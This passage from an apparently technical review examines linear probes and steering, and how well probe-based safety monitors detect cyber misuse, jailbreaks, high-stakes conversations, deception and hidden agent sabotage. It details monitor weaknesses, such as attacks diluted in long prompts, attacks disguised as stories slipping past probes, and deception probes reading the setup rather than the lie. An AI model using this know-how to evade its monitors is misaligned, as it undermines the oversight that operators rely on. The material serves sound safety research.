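### Adding up weak signals

A monitor can also read a signal that is too spread out for single-feature interventions to find. Suppose 100 features are each slightly more active when a model lies, and the average of each rises by d = 0.2 standard deviations. One such feature is nearly useless:

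AUROC = Φ(d/√2) = Φ(0.14) ≈ 0.56

If the features' noise is independent, adding up n of them multiplies the gap between the averages by n but multiplies the noise by only √n. The separation of the sum, in standard deviations, is:

D = d√n = 0.2 × 10 = 2

This gives an AUROC of Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92. Removing any one feature lowers it by only about 0.001. If the model's behaviour depended on the same sum, removing one feature would narrow the gap between lying and honesty by only 1%. Tests that remove one feature at a time would then miss the cause, but a monitor could still read the sum.

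Real features rarely have independent noise. A long prompt or an unusual topic could raise many of them together. If every pair of features has a noise correlation of ρ, then:

D = d√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A correlation of only 0.05 reduces D from 2 to 0.82 and the AUROC from 0.92 to about 0.72. Extra features hardly help, because D can never exceed d/√ρ, however many features are added. Here that limit is 0.89, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74.

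A trained probe can do better when the features differ in how they respond. Suppose half the features rise when the model lies and the other half fall, while the shared noise moves them all up or down together. Subtracting one half from the other cancels the shared noise and brings the AUROC back to about 0.93. The probe learns this subtraction from its training data, so it will cancel noise in deployment only if that noise has the same pattern as in training.

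### Why good reading directions can be weak levers

Cancelling noise is also a reason why the best direction for a probe may be a bad one for steering. Take an activation with two coordinates, where e is noise that affects both:

h₁ = z + e

h₂ = 0.1e

A probe can compute h₁ − 10h₂, which equals z exactly, so its direction is (1, −10). But the average activation differs between lies and honest answers only along (1, 0). The cosine similarity between the two directions is about 0.10, even though the probe is perfect. If the later layers use h₁, a step of length 1 along (1, 0) moves h₁ by 1. A step of the same length along the probe's direction moves h₁ by only about 0.1 and almost entirely changes h₂.

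In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested directions ranging from a probe direction adjusted for noise in this way to the plain difference between the averages, using three models from different families. In every model, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for detection differed from the best for steering. Steering worked better closer to the plain difference, though its exact optimum was unstable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the plain difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matched texts.

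Sadeghi and Becker also moved directions from one model to another using a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of a probe in the target model. In 11 of 12 model pairs, the transferred difference between averages kept a smaller share of its steering effect.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in how models handle conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 on the study's measure of steering success, and it also caused refusals and repetition. An equally weighted average of four probes, each trained on one type of conflict, scored above 0.65 in six of eight conditions. A researcher who had tried only the first direction could have concluded that the model's choice was very hard to steer.

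The best layer for reading a signal can also differ from the best layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) examines how three models that process text, sound and images represent emotion. The best layer for a probe varied across nearly the whole depth of the networks, while the layer where steering worked varied much less. Steering had roughly 26 times more effect at that layer than at the probe's best layer. Late layers may hold a clear record of a decision the network has already made, so a monitor can still read the decision there, but changing the record is too late to affect it.

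### Detecting invented places

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, looked for this gap in cases where a model invents answers. They asked Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model trained to follow instructions, 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 matched questions about real things. The model invented answers to about 70% of the questions about fictional things. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly (AUROC 1.000).

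Part of this signal may simply reflect the length of the vector that represents a name before the first layer. Unfamiliar names tend to have shorter vectors, so length alone was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly. But one attention head also separated obscure real things from well-known ones with an AUROC of 0.993, which suggests the activations track how familiar a name is to the model, not only whether it looks invented.

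Galeone and colleagues built three directions to test control. The first, a detection direction, was the difference between the average activations for invented and real things. The other two came from the model's output weights, which contain a vector for each token. Moving the final activation along a token's vector makes the model more likely to produce that token. The second detection direction was the average vector for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" minus the average for confident openings such as "The". The refusal direction was the average vector for words such as "cannot" minus the average for words such as "Yes".

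Both detection directions separated the questions almost perfectly. Adding the first one made the model refuse less often and invent more answers, the opposite of the intended effect. Adding the second to layers 20 to 25 reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40%, without causing any refusals of real questions. The second direction therefore gave substantial, though incomplete, control over invented answers. One SAE feature responded to 88% of the invented names and no real ones, but multiplying its activity by up to 50 had no effect on refusals. Ablating the 500 neurons that best distinguished the two kinds of question also had no effect on refusals.

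The second detection direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the refusal direction, an angle of about 83°. The first had a cosine of −0.06. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so 0.12 is small but larger than chance would explain. Galeone and colleagues found values between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families.

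The choice of words could explain much of this consistency. Both directions have "I" among their promoted words and "The" among their subtracted words, while "It" is promoted in one and subtracted in the other. This overlap alone would give a cosine of about 0.11 if all token vectors were equally long and perpendicular. Real token vectors aren't perpendicular, so this is only a rough estimate, but using the same word lists in every model could still produce a similar cosine each time, whatever the models had learned about invented places.

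For comparison, the researchers chose a behaviour that was easy to control. When asked for JSON, a common format for structured data, the model always wrapped it in code fences, marks that tell software to display text as code. The researchers subtracted the output vector for the fence from the one for an opening brace. The resulting direction separated fenced from unfenced answers, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the fences in every test. None of 100 random directions did so. The comparison is fairly generous because this behaviour is a choice between two first tokens and the direction directly raises the score of one over the other, whereas refusing to answer takes a whole sentence.

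Galeone and colleagues tested whether the cosine between the detection and steering directions predicts if a behaviour can be steered, and concluded that it does not. The cosine was low for invented answers and apparently 1 for code fences, but the 1 came from using the same vector for detection and removal. When they built a detection direction for code fences from average activations, it was nearly perpendicular to the direction that removed them, just as with invented answers.

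There is also no unique detection direction to measure. The two detectors for invented things both worked almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many different directions can distinguish two well-separated groups. The steering directions for different behaviours differed in how well they worked as detectors. The direction that removed code fences had an AUROC of about 1, while the refusal direction had an AUROC of about 0.7 for invented things. A researcher has to run the intervention to find out which directions steer, because the angle between directions is not enough to tell.

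The angle also doesn't determine what a model does. Llama 3.2-1B had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about an invented thing, while a Qwen model refused about 40% of them. Galeone and colleagues infer that Llama's refusals must use a route that their directions don't capture. If they are right, the information about invented names does reach Llama's output by that route.

The researchers tried to combine detection with control by rotating the second detection direction 15° towards refusal. On a harder set of questions, steering with the rotated direction raised refusals of plausible-sounding invented facts from 13% to 60%, with one mistaken refusal among 55 real questions. However, they compared the rotated direction only with no steering. In an earlier test on 20 invented things, the model refused 85% of the time with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one, a difference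 of one answer, so the rotation itself may have contributed little.

### Which parts of a truth probe are causal?

Tiwari and colleagues started from a probe whose direction affected behaviour, and asked which of its SAE features caused the effect. They told Gemma-2-9B to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False". At layer 20, a truth probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

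They first ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction dᵢ lines up with the probe's direction w. They then ranked them by the gradient, or how quickly the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False" changes with a feature's activity. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, although chance would give less than one. The overlap stayed between 11 and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features.

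Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped it on 27%. Ablating features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features changed the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared ones. In every case, the model still answered "True" or "False", so the edits hadn't simply broken it.

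In the two-copy model, an equal-weight probe behaves the same way. Removing *a* changes the probe's score but not the output, while removing *b* changes both. The difference was less clear-cut in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, where even the probe-only features flipped six times as many answers as random ones. The difference also narrowed when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, with the shared features flipping 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%.

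A low overlap between the two rankings doesn't mean that only 12% of the probe is causal. Neither ranking is a good guide to a feature's effect on its own, as a comparison of equal-sized sets shows:

| 16 features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 40% |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
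| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The first row best shows what the probe reads. A feature can align perfectly with a probe and still add nothing to its score if it is rarely active, so Tiwari and colleagues trained a filter to pick the features that contributed most to the score, based on both alignment and activity. Removing 16 of these features flipped almost as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1%. The features that supplied most of the probe's score were therefore largely causal. The gap between what the probe read and what drove the answers was widest when the researchers looked only at the probe's weights.

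Causal control over the model's answers also didn't give control over its honesty. In a test on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features pushed the answer towards "True" whether or not that was correct, so removing them wouldn't make a deceptive model honest.

### Readable early in training

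If a model can contain readable information that its output doesn't use, the output might start using it later in training. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tests for this delay in Pythia, a family of open models released with saved copies from different points in training. The study used six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between step 1,000 and step 143,000. Four kinds of simple task tested whether each model preferred the right answer, some with distracting cues or a misleading prior expectation.

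Linear probes detected the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size from step 1,000. The models' own answers developed much later. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of the gap between the right answer's score and that of its best competitor was 0.524 early on and rose above 0.9 only at the final step.

Xun then added each probe's direction to the activation and compared the effect on the answer with that of random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random average. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, adding the direction made the right answer less likely. The only significant improvement came from the largest model at step 8,000 and was gone by step 16,000. Random variation alone would put about two of 48 tests outside that range, so the single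 improvement is weak evidence of a real effect.

Xun concludes that models become suitable for sensors before they become suitable for levers, so a developer might be able to monitor a model with a probe well before anyone could steer it along the same direction. This would be good for monitoring, but people making safety arguments can easily confuse detecting a behaviour with being able to control it. An AUROC of 0.99 supports using the probe as an alarm, but it doesn't show that operators could correct the model by steering it along that direction.

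The experiment supports the claim that probes can work as sensors, but only for easy targets. The probes were already close to perfect after 1,000 training steps, when the largest models' answers were barely better than chance. The probes may have been detecting something obvious from the prompt, which even an untrained network can carry forward in its activations. Xun tested no earlier checkpoints, so the results can't show whether the probes relied on this or on something the model had learned. Probes may be unable to detect deception and hidden intentions so early in training, or at all.

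The causal result may partly reflect a weak test. The standard edit had a length of 1 in every model. At the start of training, the 12-billion-parameter model's activations typically had a component of 0.038 along the probe's direction, so the edit was about 26 times larger. By the end, this component had grown to 2.16, and the same edit was less than half its size. The early edits may have done harm because they pushed the activation far outside its normal range, and the later ones may have been too small to have much effect.

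Xun answers the second worry by noting that stronger edits also had no effect, since the results stayed flat across all the strengths tested. But the standard edit changed the answer score by at most 0.016 in any model. In the two biggest models, random edits typically changed the score by 0.029 and 0.033, so an effect of 0.016 would have been undetectable there. The null results would have been much more convincing if Xun had shown that an edit of equal length in some other direction could shift the answer.

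Two further results limit the claim's scope. Xun committed in advance to testing whether causal control sets in at a predictable point as models grow or train for longer, and both tests were inconclusive. A repeat on two sizes of another open model, OLMo-2, gave weaker results in the same direction.

### Hallucinations that steering didn't correct

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found no steering effect even where detection was mediocre. They asked 500 trivia questions of seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained probes to predict wrong answers. They then added the probe-derived direction at the position just before the answer, at six strengths. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

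This was a very demanding test, because pushing a model's activations towards "correct" can't supply the name of a tournament winner that the model never learned. A more reasonable goal would have been to get the model to answer "I don't know". The count of exactly zero corrected answers is also a little suspicious, since an edit that changed many answers would probably correct a few by accident.

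The best probes had AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.73. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer predicted errors better than the probe did, by up to 0.10. A signal that doesn't drive behaviour therefore isn't necessarily good at detecting errors. The probe's one advantage was that it could flag a likely error before the model had written anything, while the answer's probability could be calculated only once the answer was finished. Even this advantage was modest, because the probes that read the activation before the first word had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.66.

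### Probes confined to causally effective directions

A probe doesn't have to ignore what the later layers use. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, trained probes that could read only directions with a strong effect on the output. Their starting point was a formula for how much a small step v raises the probability of the words that express a concept:

change ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

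As before, J is the Jacobian, so Jv is the approximate change in the logits. The list r has a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, is large when the later layers respond strongly to the step. The second, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept's words already are. If their total probability is q, responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is one half and about 0.03 when q is one in a thousand. The third, alignment, measures whether the step favours the concept's words over other words. The formula doesn't include the probe's accuracy.

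Responsiveness may help explain Gemma's behaviour with invented places. When asked about Norlandia, the model assigned about 99% of its next-token probability to a fragment of the name. The refusal words together had at most 1%, so responsiveness was no higher than 0.10, a fifth of its maximum. A small step towards refusal would therefore have had little effect, even in a good direction.

Shafran and Geva tested the formula on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the other factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, steering could make the model express the concept less. The best direction for a concept also varied between texts, and the best directions for two different texts usually had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A probe can average over many texts to find a direction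 that reads the concept well in all of them, but there may be no fixed direction that steers well in all of them.

At any one point in a text, the output was sensitive to few directions. The typical effective number was between 23 and 47 out of several thousand, depending on the model. By contrast, Sarkar and Deka estimated about 1,990 for one layer of a smaller model. The two studies used different measures, but Sarkar and Deka's estimate also covers many texts together. If the output is sensitive to only a few directions in each text, and these differ between texts, the total across texts can be large.

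For each concept, Shafran and Geva found the 128 directions with the most capacity on average and trained a probe restricted to them. These probes steered better than ordinary probes by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Their median detection accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. Much of the information needed for detection was therefore available in directions that also affect the output, at least for everyday concepts such as expressions of trust or place names.

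A monitor's operator who only wants to detect a behaviour gains nothing from better steering, though, and might not want to give up accuracy for it. The drop of 3.4 percentage points raises the error rate from 6.2% to 9.6%, an increase of more than half. The plain difference between averages also often steered about as well as the new probes, so people who do want to steer a model have a simpler option.

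### What a null steering result leaves open

All five main studies used open models with at most 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the most capable systems. Their tasks mostly had short, easily scored answers or involved concepts that particular words express. Inventing the capital of a fictional country, for example, is very different from planning to deceive someone. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a gap between detection and control for deception, but evidence on serious misbehaviour is still limited.

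Most of the interventions added a fixed direction to an activation. Even if this doesn't change the model's behaviour, the information may still reach the output through another copy or layer, or the model may use it in a way that adding a fixed direction can't reproduce. For example, if a model refuses only when a coordinate lies between 2 and 3, adding a fixed amount to that coordinate may move some runs into the range and others out of it, so the average effect could be zero.

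*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) describes a case like this. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes "overthought" medical questions, reasoning its way to wrong answers on questions it usually got right over repeated attempts. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, though always guessing the more common type would have scored 66.7%. Liu then tried 29 versions of linear steering on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved the model's accuracy.

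Erasing the overthinking direction, however, lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. Something along the direction mattered for answering correctly, even though pushing on it didn't help. A small network that Liu trained to make a more flexible edit raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and spoiling 104. Neither effect is large, and a second method of erasing the direction had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. Even so, these results are a reason not to treat the 29 failures as proof that the model ignores the information.

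Liu also found that probes can be useful without correcting the model. A related probe, trained to predict whether an answer was right, had an AUROC of only 0.610 on new questions, but it outperformed five other uncertainty measures that needed just one answer per question. When the system withheld the 40% of answers that the probe rated least reliable, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%.

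*Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models, similarly argues that failed steering weakens claims that a feature is part of the mechanism, but doesn't refute the feature's usefulness for detection.

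## How well do probes work as safety monitors?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both built probes into the monitors that check for misuse of their AI models. Neither company's paper reports, in its main text, an intervention to test whether the model uses the information the probes detect. These two systems are the best evidence that a monitor can be useful without causal localisation. The evidence is weaker for probes designed to detect a model's own deception.

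### Cyber misuse of Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each probe reads the activations from one middle layer at every token of the prompt. Some attack examples came from cybersecurity experts, and others were synthetic conversations that turn malicious over several turns. The harmless examples included ordinary chat and coding requests, as well as questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

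Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and training on prompts that long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The team therefore trained most of its probes only on short prompts and tested whether they still worked on long ones. It built the long test prompts by surrounding a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The simplest probe averages a linear score over all n tokens:

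score = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ) / n

When a probe averages over all tokens equally, an attack that takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens contributes about 0.01% of the average. This probe missed 99.1% of the attacks in long inputs. An attention probe uses a weighted average, with weights that it computes from the activations. It still missed 87.9%, probably because small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens add up.

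One of the team's new designs, MultiMax, replaces the average with maximums. It has several learned directions v₁, v₂ and so on, finds the token that scores highest along each one, and adds up those scores:

score = max(v₁·yⱼ) + max(v₂·yⱼ) + …

Here yⱼ is the activation at token j after a small network has transformed it, and each maximum runs over all tokens. Harmless text can no longer dilute an attack, and MultiMax missed only 0.4% of long attacks. But a longer prompt also has more harmless tokens that could score highly by chance. MultiMax flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts, and a version with 20 directions flagged 82% of them.

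The team selected a probe for further experiments that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score. This reduces the influence of a single stray token, and text outside that window can't dilute the score. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by trial and error, independently produced designs similar to MultiMax that were about as accurate as the windowed probe.

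| Detector | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 44.8% |
| Windowed attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
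| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The last column shows results on attack prompts that another Gemini model rewrote as stories. The windowed probe missed more than 40% of these, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

The team's overall error score counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04% and the windowed probe 2.64%. The paper claims at one point that one of its probes outperforms all the language models, but that probe's error was 2.50%, which is nearly as good as Gemini's but not better. The probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run.

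Probes cost so little to run that combining them with Flash is attractive. In the team's cascade, prompts with low probe scores pass, those with high scores trigger the alarm, and Flash classifies only the ones in between. One such cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap widely, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

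Google now runs probes in public versions of Gemini, and this research informed their design. However, the published error rates come from test sets, not the live system.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's monitor looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. It focuses on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version used separate language models to check inputs and outputs and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

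Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested linear probes as a cheaper way to monitor a model. The probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Using a probe as the first stage and a large classifier as the second cut computing costs more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. But the attackers who supplied the test prompts had been trying to beat other classifiers, so the experiment couldn't show how well the probes would withstand direct attacks.

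Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a full system and paid people to attack it. The paper has two versions with different headline figures. The abstract of the version at ICLR, a machine learning conference, reports a 5.4-fold reduction in compute and a refusal rate of 0.036% for a cascade of two language-model classifiers. The January 2026 preprint reports a 40-fold reduction and a rate of 0.05% for a later system that uses a probe as its first stage. The figures that follow are from the preprint.

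The probe reads every layer of the model and produces a score at each token, so it can stop a reply partway through. Its training labels, however, cover whole exchanges. A harmful exchange often begins innocently, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating that beginning as harmless. The researchers made two changes to deal with this. They averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token can't set off the alarm, and they weighted the training loss at each token t by:

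weight = exp(z̄ₜ) / (the sum of exp(z̄ₛ) over all tokens s)

The averaged score z̄ₜ is high when the probe classifies the text as harmful. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe receives almost no penalty for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. A high score during a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a heavy penalty.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe let through about 1.4% of them, nearly matching a classifier that Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifier did.

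In the final system, the probe watches every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a monitor scores real traffic but normally doesn't act on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

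Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The preprint reports 0.073% for the team's own implementation of the older design, which makes the drop about a third. It also reports 0.036% for the cascade without probes, which is lower than 0.05%, so the probe's clearest benefit was that it used less compute.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the system. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got more than five of eight dangerous questions answered in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. No attack managed this for all eight. The rate of serious vulnerabilities was the lowest of the four systems in the preprint, but one success is too few to rank them. Attackers found five in 569,000 attempts on the cascade without probes. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield about 1.7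 on average, and one or none almost half the time. The test suggests that screening all the traffic with a probe that uses little compute didn't badly weaken the defence. Anthropic's claim that internal representations are harder to manipulate than outputs would need a separate test, because the attackers faced the probe and the classifier together.

### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect a broader category, conversations in which a model's reply could lead to significant harm, such as those involving medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on conversations that GPT-4o had written, using activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, and tested them on six datasets from other sources.

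Probes trained to detect high-stakes conversations had a mean AUROC above 0.91 and used about a millionth of the compute of a language-model monitor. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where false alarms directly affect users.

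GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers discarded any conversation whose stakes it rated as middling or uncertain, so real traffic would probably be harder still. However, training the probes on as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where they would run improved them significantly. With more examples, the probes outscored the best prompted language model, although the researchers didn't give the language models the same extra training.

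Some of the probe's mistakes came from single words. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but stopped doing so when the researchers deleted "emergency". This edit tests how the prompt's wording affects the probe's score. The paper's main text reports no intervention on the activations, so the experiments don't show whether Llama itself treats these conversations differently.

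### What the rates mean in use

A short formula combines the rarity of harmful cases with a monitor's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR):

odds that a flagged case is harmful = odds before the flag × TPR / FPR

In the earlier example, 100 conversations in a million are harmful, so the odds that any one is harmful are about 1 to 10,000. A flag from a monitor with 95% detection and a 1% false positive rate multiplies those odds by 95, but under 1% of the flags are correct, because the monitor flags 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. If one conversation in a hundred were harmful, about half of the flags would be correct.

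A second stage can help enormously. If it has the same rates and makes its errors independently, it multiplies the odds by 95 again:

harmful cases left: 95 × 0.95 ≈ 90

false alarms left: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

About 47% of the remaining flags are right. In exchange, the system now misses about ten harmful conversations instead of five.

If the two stages' errors are independent, the second stage flags only 1% of the harmless conversations that the first flagged by mistake. This is optimistic, because the two stages often make the same mistakes. For example, a probe and a language model could both mistake a question about the Equifax breach for an attack. If the second stage flagged 10% of the first stage's false alarms, about 1,000 would remain, and only 8% of the final flags would be correct. If it repeated all of them, that figure would fall back to under 1%. Agreement on harmful conversations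 is less of a problem, because the system misses fewer attacks when both stages catch the same ones. It can then detect up to 95 of the 100.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the Haiku classifier's scores correlated less with their probe's scores than with another text classifier's. This is a good reason to pair a probe with a text monitor. But they measured the correlation on jailbreak attempts, and the number of false alarms depends on how the scores correlate on harmless exchanges. Their second stage also depends on the probe by design, because the probe's score gets 55% of the weight in the final score.

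At the published rates, if 100 in a million ordinary short prompts were attacks, Google's windowed probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so about 1.3% of its flags would be right. Anthropic's system would escalate 55,000 exchanges in a million and refuse 500. If 100 of the million were harmful, at most a fifth of those refusals could be correct. A company might accept this when a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary refusal, but suspending users' accounts on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

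### Deception probes

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes simple probes for deception in Llama-3.3-70B. Apollo trained them with logistic regression on pairs of runs in which the model makes the same factual statement, after being told to be honest in one run and deceptive in the other. It tested them on more realistic cases, including sandbagging and hiding insider trading. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, according to Denamganaï's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

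Apollo Research calls the probes "decent" but "imperfect". They sometimes fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception, and sometimes on honest replies for no apparent reason. They also fired far less on replies to ordinary instructions than on honest replies in the deception tests, so they may partly respond to deception as a topic. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes just by reading the transcripts, even though Apollo had spent more effort on improving the probes. A version of the probes trained on SAE features did somewhat worse. Apollo mentions no interventions on the model in its summary.

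Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested probes of this type on a wider range of lies in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, and the probes did much worse. On a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, probes using Apollo's original instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets. On one dataset, where the model is pressured to lie about facts it knows, the AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing because the probe usually scored honest answers higher than lies. In one example, it flagged a truthful answer in a scenario about Boeing where loyalty to the company called for a lie.

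The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and trained a probe on each. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised the mean AUROC to 0.797. However, they picked it by its score on that same dataset, which inflates the result. An operator would have to choose a probe before knowing what kind of lie to expect.

Probes trained on examples from the dataset they were tested on reached at least 0.993 in nine of the ten cases. The activations therefore contained something that separated lies from honest answers in nearly every dataset, though in some it could have been an incidental cue. Finding a direction that also worked on other datasets was harder. Natarajan and colleagues recommend building separate probes for particular threats instead of looking for one universal detector. Changing the instructions affected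 performance far more than changing the factual statements, and they infer from this that the probes detect deceptive intent. The main text doesn't support this inference with an intervention.

### Probes against text monitors

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable comparison for probes. The researchers trained probes on FIBS, a dataset of about 163,000 transcripts containing honest statements and lies, and tested them on sabotage by AI agents. Some of the probes are much larger than linear ones and combine activations from six layers and many tokens.

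The agents had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task that the user hadn't requested. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied the agent's answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The monitor's score is the difference between the probe's readings on the two answers. Any reaction to the topic of the conversation should appear in both readings, so the subtraction removes it.

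With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probes had an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of sabotage tasks, compared with 97.7% for the strongest text monitor. On a second set the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The gap was much wider at a strict threshold with a 1% false positive rate, where one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the sabotage onwards than a text monitor running on Kimi K3.

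The text monitors were at a disadvantage because they had access to neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt. The probes read activations from the agent itself, which had been instructed to carry out the side task. A probe could not have succeeded just by recognising that instruction, since the harmless examples included earlier steps from the same runs. But an agent that decided on sabotage by itself would have no such instruction for its activations to reflect. Some commercial models might also have made stronger text monitors, but their providers blocked many of the requests.

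False alarms are a bigger problem for agents than for single replies. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of harmless 50-step runs would have at least one. Hollinsworth and colleagues say false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments. Their main text reports no interventions on the activations.

Denamganaï argues that a monitor with access to a model's internals can beat one that reads the transcript, but only on questions the transcript doesn't settle. This is true if the text monitor extracts everything the transcript contains. Real text monitors miss things and cost money, so a probe can be worth having even when all the evidence is in the text. The argument still matters for interpreting Apollo's results, and Apollo itself says it would like to see harder tests, where a reader can't easily tell from the transcript that the model is being deceptive.

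### Misuse is easier to label than intent

Researchers can label whether a prompt asks for help with an attack without considering which model receives it, so they can build large datasets, reuse them for new models and check the monitor's mistakes. Labels for a model's intent are much less reliable because the same sentence can be a lie in one case and the truth in another, as with the identical denials in Al Zami and colleagues' data.

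There is also good reason to expect activations to contain information about misuse, because a model has to process a request to answer it, and the text contains everything a person could use to recognise an attack. This argument doesn't extend to a model's own goals. A model may not represent its goals in a form that a probe can read, and it may not have stable goals at all.

Models also rarely deceive people spontaneously, so researchers usually instruct, pressure or train them to deceive. A probe can then perform well by detecting the setup rather than the deception, as Kumar's probe seems to have done when it scored correct answers as highly as lies. For all these reasons, a probe's success on unseen attack prompts is weak evidence that a similar probe would catch a model concealing its own plans.

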